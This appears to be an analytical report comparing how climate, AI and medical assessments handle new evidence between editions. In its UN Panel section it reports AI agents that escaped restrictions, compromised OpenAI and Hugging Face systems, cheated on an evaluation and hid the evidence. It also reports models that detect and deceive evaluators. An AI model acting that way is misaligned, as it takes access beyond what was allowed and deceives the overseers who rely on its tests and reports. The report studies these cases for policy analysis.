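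Since 2023, a group of scientists led by Piers Forster has published a quicker alternative, *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, every year in a scientific journal. It recalculates the main measurements from the Sixth Assessment's physical-science report, such as emissions, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget, using new data and methods as close as possible to the IPCC's. The remaining carbon budget is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit.

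The updates can change estimates substantially. The IPCC had estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. In the edition covering 2024, Forster and colleagues estimated 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. Five years of emissions, at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, account for only about 200 billion tonnes of the 370 billion tonne drop, and revised estimates account for much of the rest.

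The journal's reviewers check each edition, but governments don't approve it. A delegate can therefore reject the new figure without going back on anything their government has accepted, but no government can delay the update or bargain over its wording. The series also has some of the IPCC's authority, since governments have already accepted the report that established the methods. But it covers only quantities that scientists can recalculate and does not reassess the literature on impacts or policy.

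### Biodiversity and ozone

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) also lets governments help shape the questions, review drafts and approve summaries. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which compares both bodies with the UN Panel on AI, reports that IPBES assessments take about three years. IPBES saves time partly by assessing subjects such as pollinators or invasive species separately. Readers get each report sooner but can't easily compare one with the next.

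Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments must have the science assessed at least every four years. The treaty sets this interval, so the parties don't renegotiate it each time the way IPCC members do. Scientists write and review the assessment. Governments don't approve its text line by line, but they use it when deciding whether to tighten controls. This suggests that governments will act on findings they haven't approved, at least when the subject is narrow and the treaty already specifies what the findings are for.

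### What carries over to AI

Several parts of the IPCC's procedure would fit into an annual cycle. An AI body could publish review comments with the authors' replies, keep a core outline from one edition to the next, and update a few indicators frequently, separately from the full report. Line-by-line approval could fit too, since it took only twelve days in 2021. Its larger problem is that governments could demand changes or, if the text needed consensus, block the summary.

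The UN Panel works without government approval, so it can publish quickly, but governments have not committed themselves to its findings as they do with an IPCC summary. Oweke writes that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke also notes that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. This makes them a poor substitute for IPCC special reports, which get the full IPCC review.

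The IPCC's long drafting period would not suit an AI report. The IPCC took four years to go from scoping its physical-science report to publishing it. An AI report on that timetable would address questions chosen before most of the systems it discussed existed. An AI body could instead keep a set outline for slow-moving subjects, such as employment, and leave space for new subjects until close to the cut-off.

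Climate science also has a shared research schedule, which AI lacks. Modelling groups around the world run the same set of experiments in coordinated rounds, and many authors told Connors and colleagues that the next assessment should wait for the next round. AI companies release models whenever they are ready, and testers often use different methods. An assessment body could ask several independent testers to run a common set of tests shortly before each cut-off, but it would need access to the models.

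Access to data is a bigger obstacle in AI than in climate science. Many institutions measure temperature and sea level, and outsiders can check their data, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about how people use their products and how those products fail. A longer review period would not supply that evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that a single AI conference received over 25,000 paper submissions that year, while researchers still had very little evidence on what people use AI models for.

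Bommasani also argues that AI has no established process for forming a scientific consensus. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence, but thinks its writers should report existing agreement and leave creating it to others. IPCC authors meet repeatedly to settle disagreements by discussion, without voting, and use standard terms to describe what remains uncertain. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference try something similar, although he acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding.

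Yearly indicators like Forster's would be the most useful thing to borrow for AI, and one of the hardest to build. Forster and colleagues can recalculate warming every year because climate scientists agree on what to measure and how. AI researchers have no equally accepted measure of capability, and their tests soon become too easy for new models. A yearly AI series would need several measures, and researchers would have to run older models on each new test that replaced an old one. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a change in the figures came from the models or the test.

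## How have international AI assessments handled evidence that arrives between reports?

The two international bodies that assess AI have no agreed indicators to recalculate every year, so they have handled new evidence mainly by publishing extra documents between their full reports. Together they issued eight publications between May 2024 and November 2026.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
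| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report: interim report | General-purpose AI, in a first version for comment |
| January 2025 | First full report | The same subject in full, with a late note on o3 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI |
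| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel: Preliminary Report | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven domains |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief | AI agents and loss of human control |
| November 2026 | Second thematic brief | AI capacity-building |

### Late evidence and the first full report

The International AI Safety Report's main editions are timed to government summits on AI. The interim report came out just before the summit in Seoul, the first full report before the one in Paris, and the second before the one in New Delhi. A summit gives the writers a deadline and an audience, but companies don't schedule their model releases around it.

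OpenAI announced its o3 results on 20 December 2024, 15 days after writing had stopped on the first full report and 40 days before publication. Bengio, the chair, made two late additions to the report, a note on the results and daggers marking sentences that had become doubtful. The daggers were probably more useful, because readers who went straight to one chapter would still see them. The note was weaker than a chapter because it gave the chair's reading of results that a company had reported about its own model, whereas the chapters drew on many experts' judgement of published research.

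After the report, the series published nothing until the first Key Update on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months later. By then, the evidence in the full report was more than ten months old. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months grows about sixfold, and one that doubles every seven months nearly triples.

### The two Key Updates

*First key update* (2025), a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three main findings. AI capabilities had improved significantly in areas including mathematics, coding and scientific research. Systems were becoming better at acting autonomously. Some research suggested that AI systems may be able to detect when they are being evaluated and deceive the evaluators.

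The first two findings described more capable AI than the January report had. Bengio and his co-authors also revised the explanation for the gains, attributing recent progress mainly to new training methods and to extra computing while a model works on a problem, rather than to larger models. This matters to regulators who use a model's size, or the computing used to train it, as a proxy for risk.

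If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, every reassuring test result deserves less confidence, including those the January report had already cited. A dagger beside those results would have warned readers. But the Key Updates came out as separate documents, so anyone who read only the January report would have missed the warning.

The second Key Update followed 41 days later. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) reported that 12 companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how a company will manage the risks of its most advanced models. Implementation could be mixed, and outsiders had difficulty verifying it. Safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. The count of 12 could go out of date as soon as another company published a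 framework, but the difficulty of checking what companies do is likely to last much longer.

Each Key Update covered only part of the subject and was far shorter than a full report, which runs to hundreds of pages. Both updates had some outside involvement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel, and credits four Australian organisations as contributors. A list of contributors is much weaker evidence of scrutiny than the IPCC's published comments and replies, because it doesn't show what anyone questioned or how the writers responded.

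### How the 2026 report absorbed them

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote the February 2026 report as a new text. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how people can manage them, which includes the subjects of both Key Updates. The writers again refer to the 12 companies, but describe them as having published or updated a framework during 2025, which is looser than the description in the Australian summary. They also state the finding on evaluations more firmly, reporting that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

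A policymaker interested in these subjects could therefore stop using the Key Updates in February 2026, when the second had been current for only ten weeks. The schedule left the longest gap right after the first full report and put three publications into less than four months. If the two updates had been evenly spaced, no gap between January 2025 and February 2026 would have been longer than about four months. However, Bengio and his co-writers may have needed most of 2025 to gather enough evidence for a worthwhile update.

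The Key Updates' main findings also did not cover the four subjects that the second full report dropped. The series' coverage of copyright, for example, is therefore still based on evidence from before December 2024, and nobody has withdrawn it or confirmed that it is current.

The Australian department still counted two Key Updates since January 2025 when it last revised its two pages, on 1 June 2026. This suggests that the second full report had gone almost four months without its own update. The next major event came that summer, and the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, wrote an assessment of it.

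### The UN Panel's mandate and first report

Besides its annual report and thematic briefs, the UN Panel can give the General Assembly up to two updates a year on its work. A spoken update can alert governments to new evidence, but it doesn't change any published finding. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of the Assembly's session on the Panel on 19 June 2026. It carries a warning that it may contain errors and is not an official UN record, so it would be a poor source to cite in place of a revised report.

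The Panel had to produce its first report quickly. At the first meeting, in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they would settle their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment "in the span of a few months" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Manushya Foundation, a non-governmental organisation, says the report was drafted in three months, counts 386 references in it, and calls it a "citation collage" without conviction. Part of this complaint concerns the mandate, which leaves policy choices to governments. The short drafting time is fairer to criticise, since 40 people who had never worked together had to cover a very broad subject.

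The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. The Panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French. Delegates to the first Global Dialogue had five days to read the report. Soon after, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the report established the Panel's independence.

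The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised "thematic briefs addressing developments as they arise" in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). The first brief is the best available test of how an international body handles evidence that can't wait for the next annual report.

### The September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and fuller reports followed on 26 August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure and 26 days after the fuller reports. If the Panel had held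 its findings for the next annual report, due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, governments would have waited about eight months after the fuller reports.

The Panel used disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research on misalignment. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the investigators took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had no fee to protect, but they depended on OpenAI for access and had little time to examine events that had gone on for weeks. Much of what the Panel knew about the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI or from people it had let in.

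OpenAI's account changed over those two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* has separate entries for July, August and September. The company at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, but by September it attributed the intrusion to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A brief written in July would probably have treated the incident as a security failure, so waiting gave the Panel more information. The Panel's interpretation resembles OpenAI's later one, but the Panel relied partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so the resemblance does not independently confirm OpenAI's account.

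The Panel's argument depends on a distinction between errors and misalignment, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands the request or makes a random mistake, and engineers can often reduce such errors by making the system more competent. In misalignment, a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Greater competence may make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel regards the incident as a documented example of misalignment because the agents pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence.

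The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the main warning of the Panel's Preliminary Report a step further. In July the Panel had warned that safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities, which suggests that faster work on safeguards might solve the problem. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel calls the problem "not only a question of speed". Agents may come to understand the safeguards and plan around them, in which case building the same kinds of safeguards faster might not be enough.

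One incident can support only part of that argument. It shows that agents can behave this way in a real company's systems, but not how often they do so or whether more capable agents would defeat better safeguards. The Panel partly acknowledges this. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur, and it notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It also distinguishes what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents.

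The publicity was less restrained. The Panel's press release contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Common Dreams put "unravelling" in its headline. On the same day, at an event in New York, several Panel members warned against apocalyptic language. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio told reporters that scientists must distinguish what they know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. The press release also made that distinction, but the Common Dreams headline left it out.

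### An unedited text with a version number

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", a label UN bodies use for documents released before the usual editing, often because a meeting is about to begin. In this case the meeting was the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of state and government gather in New York. The label refers to editing, so readers cannot tell from it how thoroughly other scientists checked the findings. Oweke's remark that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports would also apply to an edited version.

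The press release and web page for the brief show small signs of haste, though none that affect the science. The press release prints one sentence of a quotation from Panel member Qinghua Lu twice. The web page gives slightly different titles for the brief in its heading and its description, which could confuse people who want to cite it.

On the same page, the Panel promises to post updated versions at the same link and to list the earlier ones below. The first file's name includes a version number and a date, so a ministry that relied on it in September can later identify which text it used. This is better than silently correcting a document or leaving a known error in place. However, the Panel does not promise to list the changes and the reasons for them, and without such a list readers would have to compare the versions line by line. At the end of September, the page still offered only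 the version of 21 September.

UN Secretary-General Guterres endorsed the report before it had been edited. He issued a strong statement of support on the day of publication, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also encouraged experts from AI companies and government safety institutes to engage further. These experts could act as late reviewers if the Panel took up their comments in a revised version. But the Panel might find it awkward to weaken a central finding that the Secretary-General had already endorsed.

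### The objections of October 2026

Fifteen days after the brief came out, three researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden objected to the Panel's choice of case, its framing and the remedies it discussed (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

They first ask why the Panel chose this incident over others, and why it treated the incident as a problem of agents. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They argue that by beginning with a spectacular case, the Panel made agentic AI look like a new category of technology that needed new technical answers. This drew attention away from the ordinary question of who built the system and what incentives they had to neglect security.

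The Panel had described the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control of AI. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long worried about had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These are good reasons to study the incident, but they don't explain why it deserved the first brief ahead of subjects such as AI-enabled fraud or harm to children, which may affect far more people. A published rule for choosing subjects would not have fully satisfied Tucker and colleagues, but it would have given them specific criteria to dispute.

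Their second objection is that the Panel blames the model for what the company did. Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did what its builders had set it up to do, because harmful shortcuts become the logical route when agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They object to phrases that make the agents seem responsible, and to the Panel's use of the agents' written output as evidence of their motives. The Panel had written, for example, that agents, to benefit the group, "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward. Tucker and colleagues respond that the agents' output is only a plausible continuation of the training data and the input, and doesn't reveal an intention.

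The Panel had already answered some of this criticism in the brief. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, it explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. The Panel also identified failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and incident response, all of which were people's responsibility. In its press release, it described neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but said the "more insidious and grave concern" was the way current training can give agents goals of their own. The critics are therefore right that the Panel treated the company's conduct as secondary, but wrong that it left the subject out.

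The Panel's case for misalignment depends heavily on actions that investigators can check from records, such as entering a system or altering a file. Claims that an agent acted willingly, or for the benefit of a group, depend far more on interpreting text. The Panel could delete those claims and keep its main finding, so the disagreement about the agents' writing is narrower than it looks. "Willingly" is hard to defend after the disclaimer, and a revised version could easily omit it.

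Even if both sides used the same words, they would still disagree about whether the agents' misbehaviour came from the test or from their training. If the agents misbehaved only because OpenAI gave them an ill-designed test in a badly secured environment, competent engineering and liability for negligence might be enough to prevent a repeat. But if training often produces agents that pursue unintended goals and hide what they are doing, a secure environment would contain the problem without removing its cause, and perhaps only until agents became more capable. The incident can't show which explanation is right because the flawed environment and the misaligned behaviour occurred together. Researchers would need to place similar agents in well-secured environments, with tasks they could complete honestly, and see whether the behaviour persisted.

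Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of favouring technical fixes over liability. The Panel did describe civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It also listed the difficulties of proving what caused a harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm, and suggested that insurers could reward safer conduct. Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action, and that a case built on it would not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

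The Panel's mandate forbids it to recommend policy, so it did not choose between these remedies. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. Yet even without a recommendation, a panel can steer readers through the order in which it presents options and the space it gives to the drawbacks of each. If the Panel lists the legal difficulties of liability, it should be as frank about how poorly technical safeguards work. It does admit that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, and concludes that developers need several layers of protection.

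Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, made a similar objection in November with legal proceedings in mind. By then a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on how the models behaved, and neglect the environment and management's decisions, may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. They criticise the language of companies and officials generally, but a company under investigation could also cite a UN brief on misalignment in its favour, whatever the Panel intended.

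Most of the Panel's statements defending its approach predate this criticism. At the September event, co-chair Maria Ressa said that people had for too long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much, and that the truth was more nuanced. Her remark addresses the charge of alarmism better than the charge that the Panel went too easy on OpenAI.

### The November brief

The second thematic brief, on AI capacity-building, came out two months after the first. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN)'s summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the findings two days later, on the eve of a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the government of Barbados were holding in Bridgetown.

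The Panel concluded that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. It can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or develop its own tools for particular tasks. Task-specific tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Besides access to AI systems, a country needs expertise, suitable data, effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate what it uses. The Panel considers data and its governance the most reusable investment and the one that currently attracts the least money.

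Unlike the first brief, this one did not respond to a single event. Countries build skills and institutions over years, and most of the Panel's conclusions would probably have held until May 2027. Publishing a brief gave delegates the conclusions before a summit and let the Panel treat one subject in more detail than a report with seven domains allows. The Panel's definition of a thematic brief covers both purposes, so a government can't infer from a new brief that something urgent has happened.

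Xinhua reports the Panel as saying that countries can avoid many AI risks by developing narrower systems or adapting open models. But according to UNIN, the Panel also found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A country that adapts an open model for such a language may depend less on foreign companies but have a system that is easier to misuse. The Panel suggests that countries test systems with questions developed by native speakers, which would help them find out whether their systems have these problems.

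### The two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 40 days from the o3 results to the Chair's note; over eight months from the first full report to the first Key Update | 26 days from the fuller incident reports to the September brief |
| Scope between reports | Broad: capabilities in one update, safeguards in the other | One incident and its wider meaning; then one slow-moving subject |
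| Level of review | Writers, an expert advisory panel and outside contributors | Panel members; less scrutiny for briefs than for annual reports |
| Superseded text | Daggers before publication; separate updates afterwards; then a new edition | Report and briefs kept side by side; versions of the September brief to be listed |

The UN Panel's fastest response was only slightly quicker than Bengio's note, and the circumstances were similar. In both cases, the evidence arrived a few weeks before a scheduled date, which was the January publication for the note and High-Level Week for the brief. If OpenAI had announced the o3 results in February 2025, the response would have taken much longer. Neither body has yet shown that it can respond within a month regardless of the time of year.

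The Panel already has a format for that situation, the brief, which can cover one subject without reopening the other six domains. Bengio and his co-writers instead used each Key Update to review a large part of their field. A Key Update is therefore more useful to readers who want to know how the field as a whole has changed, while a brief is more useful to those who have to respond to a particular event. Two briefs a year will leave most of a seven-domain report unchanged, and readers can't tell whether the Panel reviewed the remaining findings and found them sound or didn't review them.

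There is little evidence of how either the Safety Report's Key Updates or the UN Panel's findings were reviewed. The Safety Report had an established advisory panel and outside contributors to call on for its Key Updates. The UN Panel had 40 members with a wide range of expertise, and its findings were "not subject to UN review or approval", which saved time. Neither body's list of names shows how many people checked a particular sentence. For a brief about a single incident, a few reviewers who know the technical records may matter more than a large committee.

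The Panel has the better rule for keeping old versions of a brief, but Bengio's daggers are still the better way to warn readers. An official reading the Preliminary Report's discussion of AI agents also needs to know about the September brief, and a link beside the relevant finding would be enough. The Panel could add such links to a published web text at any time, whereas Bengio could not add them to copies of a report that governments had already downloaded.

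## How does a continuously updated review work?

In a rolling review, the authors revise the existing text when new evidence appears. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report instead publish another document and leave the old one unchanged. Medicine has the longest experience with rolling reviews, which medical researchers call living systematic reviews.

*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed the method because finished research was taking years to reach the people who needed it. Across 28 priority topics in neurotrauma (injuries to the brain and spinal cord), the median time between a study's publication and its appearance in a systematic review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. The paper suggested replacing occasional bursts of work with moderate, continuous work on an online text.

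### From protocol to revised text

Cochrane (2019) published instructions for living reviews after piloting five. Following a 2017 paper by Elliott and others, it advises authors to start one only if the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion.

The review team first writes a protocol in which they state which studies count, how often they will search, what kind of result will make them republish, and when they will stop updating the review. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome study later. They then complete an ordinary peer-reviewed review, which becomes the baseline.

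After that, they search the main databases and trial registries every month, and sources such as conference proceedings less often. A librarian or other search specialist processes the results, for instance by removing duplicates, and two authors screen the rest. In the pilots, the specialist's work took between 30 minutes and six hours a month. Once a year, the team checks whether the search terms still match the words researchers use.

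What happens next depends on what the search finds:

| Result of the monthly search | What the authors and editors do |
|---|---|
| No new studies | Post the new search date; the conclusions stand |
| New studies, unlikely to change the conclusions | Hold them for later, with an editor's approval, and post how many are waiting |
| New studies, likely to change the conclusions | Announce that an update is coming, revise the whole review and keep searching meanwhile |

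The difficult step is judging whether a study is "likely to change the conclusions". Cochrane acknowledges that nobody has established numerical thresholds for this. Authors can try to predict how a study would affect the conclusions, or add its data and rerun the analysis. Cochrane's sample protocol calls for a new version when new evidence changes a main finding or the level of confidence in it, covers a new group of people or a new treatment, or reveals a serious new harm.

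If studies arrive quickly, the authors may publish at fixed intervals instead. The busiest pilot review published every four months. Such a review is still a living review as long as its authors keep watching the evidence between versions and tell readers what they find.

Elliott and colleagues proposed matching the amount of peer review to the size of the change. Under their proposal, an update that changes only the search date needs no peer review. An editor can approve new data that barely alter the results, but a changed conclusion needs fast and thorough review by outside experts.

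Readers also need to know what changed. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, extended PRISMA, a widely used checklist of what a systematic review should report, to cover living reviews. They ask review authors to put a version number in the title, explain what prompted the new version, list the added studies and justify any change of method. Review authors should also state when nothing has changed. Between versions, readers can check a separate status notice to see whether the review is still active and whether new studies are waiting to be added.

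A team retires a living review when one of the conditions for starting it no longer holds: decision-makers no longer need the answer, the answer has become reasonably certain, or new studies have stopped appearing. Cochrane recommends checking these conditions every year and, when a review is retired, publishing a final update to tell readers that it is no longer living. No team had used this procedure when Cochrane issued its guidance in December 2019.

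### The problem of repeated looks

Frequent updating makes false alarms more likely. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time, so a single test of a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing again each time the data grow adds another chance of one. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

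Five independent tests would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and ten would give 40%. The risk is lower in a growing data set because each test reuses the earlier data. But it still rises with repeated testing, and with unlimited tests a false alarm becomes certain.

Sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The strength of evidence is usually measured by the z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, with five planned looks at equal intervals, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. An early claim therefore needs very strong evidence, while the last look is only slightly stricter than a single test. The overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5%.

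Trial Sequential Analysis, a program built by the Copenhagen Trial Unit, applies such thresholds to meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. *Major mistakes or errors in the use of trial sequential analysis* explains that the program first calculates how much data a meta-analysis would need to detect an effect of a chosen size. Many meta-analyses have too little data, and the article cites a finding that 70% of those in Cochrane reviews had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in risk.

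Yet Cochrane tells review teams not to use sequential methods for the main analyses of living reviews. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) allows an exception for a series of studies that researchers planned in advance to pool. Elliott and colleagues explain that sequential methods are designed to decide whether an effect exists, whereas readers usually want to know how large it is. They add that an estimate publicised because it has just crossed a threshold may be biased.

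Reviewers also have less control than the people running a trial, who can stop it when the result crosses the line. Other researchers decide whether to run the next study, and they may run it because the results so far look promising. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* treats this as a separate problem, because the number of studies in a review then depends partly on what the earlier ones found.

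The article also quotes a compromise that Simmonds, Salanti, McKenzie and Elliott proposed in 2017. Ordinary methods may be enough for a living review that only presents the best current evidence, provided the reviewers know that the results may change. More caution may be needed if people will use the review to make decisions. By that standard, a scientific assessment for governments may need the extra caution.

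Reviewers can also use Bayesian statistics to be cautious. They begin with a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible before the data arrive. A sceptical prior stops one striking early study from dominating. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds, 2010) uses a prior for how much the true effect varies between studies, which reviewers can't reliably estimate from two or three trials alone.

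Search frequency and statistical methods still vary between reviews. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* planned weekly searches and Trial Sequential Analysis. A recent protocol, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, plans searches every six months, extra updates after major events, and no special statistical methods. Cochrane may yet standardize practice, since it announces in *For authors* that its Handbook will have its first chapter on living reviews.

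### One finding on AI, worked through

Suppose an assessment body continuously updates its finding on whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. Governments care about this because some of the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. The trials below are hypothetical.

The body's protocol includes only randomised trials in which people without laboratory training attempt physical tasks, one group with an AI model and the other with only an internet search engine. It excludes written tests because someone can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out. The measure is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Biosecurity experts decide beforehand that a ratio of 1.5, meaning a 50% higher success rate, would matter for policy.

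They also agree on the wording. The body will write that AI "probably helps" if the pooled ratio is at least 1.5 and its 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1. It will write that AI "gives no important help" if the whole interval is below 1.5. Otherwise, it will call the effect uncertain.

In the first trial, 30 of 150 people succeed with AI and 24 of 150 without it. The ratio is 1.25, with an interval from 0.77 to 2.03, so the body calls the effect uncertain. A year later, a second trial tests a newer model, and 48 of 150 people succeed with AI and 24 of 150 without it. The ratio is 2.0, with an interval from 1.30 to 3.09. The body pools the trials by averaging the logarithms of the two ratios, giving more weight to the more precise one. The pooled ratio is 1.62, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.25.

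Whether the text should change depends on the test:

| Test | Result | Revise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | z-score of 2.93, above 1.96 | Yes |
| O'Brien–Fleming, second of five looks | z-score of 2.93, below 3.23 | Not yet |
| Change of at least 50% in the estimate | 1.62 is only 1.3 times 1.25 | No |
| The protocol's own rule | Ratio above 1.5, interval above 1 | Yes |

The 50% test is one of the signals that Shojania and colleagues used to judge when medical reviews had gone out of date. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* calls its cut-offs subjective and arbitrary. All four tests are defensible, so a body that chose among them after seeing the second trial could justify either answer. Because its protocol fixes the test beforehand, the body changes the text from "uncertain" to "probably helps".

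The pooling above assumes that both trials estimate the same underlying effect, but the second trial tested a different model, a complication that rarely arises in drug trials. The newer model may be more helpful, in which case the pooled ratio of 1.62 describes neither model. The difference may also be due to chance, since two trials of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in six even if the models were equally helpful. The body should therefore report the newest model's result beside the pooled one and name the model in the same sentence.

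Waiting for the stricter threshold protects governments from false alarms, but it also delays warnings about real risks, and companies might replace the model before the next trial finishes. A reasonable compromise is to revise the text at once, mark the new wording as provisional and state what result would reverse it.

Testers could make later updates easier by coordinating. *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can plan a pooled analysis before collecting the data, and can often include older studies too. If several governments' AI institutes agreed to use the same tasks and measure the same outcomes, each new trial would fit into the existing analysis. Analyses planned in advance are also the setting in which Cumpston and Flemyng accept sequential methods.

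### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 was the largest test of living reviews. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found 97 living reviews on the disease by November 2022. The topic met all of Cochrane's criteria for starting a living review, and review authors were highly motivated for a while.

Most of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 were not kept up to date. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 that Cochrane had published. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once. Six teams had promised an update every four to six months, and one kept to its schedule. Turner and McDonald support living reviews and helped write Cochrane's guidance on them.

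De Silva and colleagues then looked for missing evidence in the 16 reviews of treatment and prevention that Cochrane still labelled as living. They compared the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's national COVID-19 guidelines, whose developers had reported weekly updates. The reviews lacked 119 of the 241 relevant trials. Only one of the missing trials had come out before the review's last search, while 49 came out between that search and the review's publication, and 69 came out afterwards. The searches had worked well, but publication was slow and updates were rare.

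The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and reviews that were updated typically published a new version 410 days after the previous one. At that pace, the evidence in a review is roughly 18 months old by the time a new version replaces it. A measure of AI that doubled every four months would grow about 25-fold in that time, compared with 13-fold over the 15 months it takes to replace the evidence in an annual report with a three-month lag. A neglected living review can therefore be further out of date than a punctual annual report, while its label misleads readers into thinking it is current.

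Editing caused much of the delay. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but it published none of the 13 submitted after it reorganised its editorial work that quickly. One author complained that her team's reviews were out of date again by the time they appeared. Teams also lost funding, and clinicians went back to their normal jobs. Teams reviewing diagnostic tests had to screen a growing number of poor studies that added nothing new, and one team gave up for that reason. These explanations come from interviews with only six authors, although between them they had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

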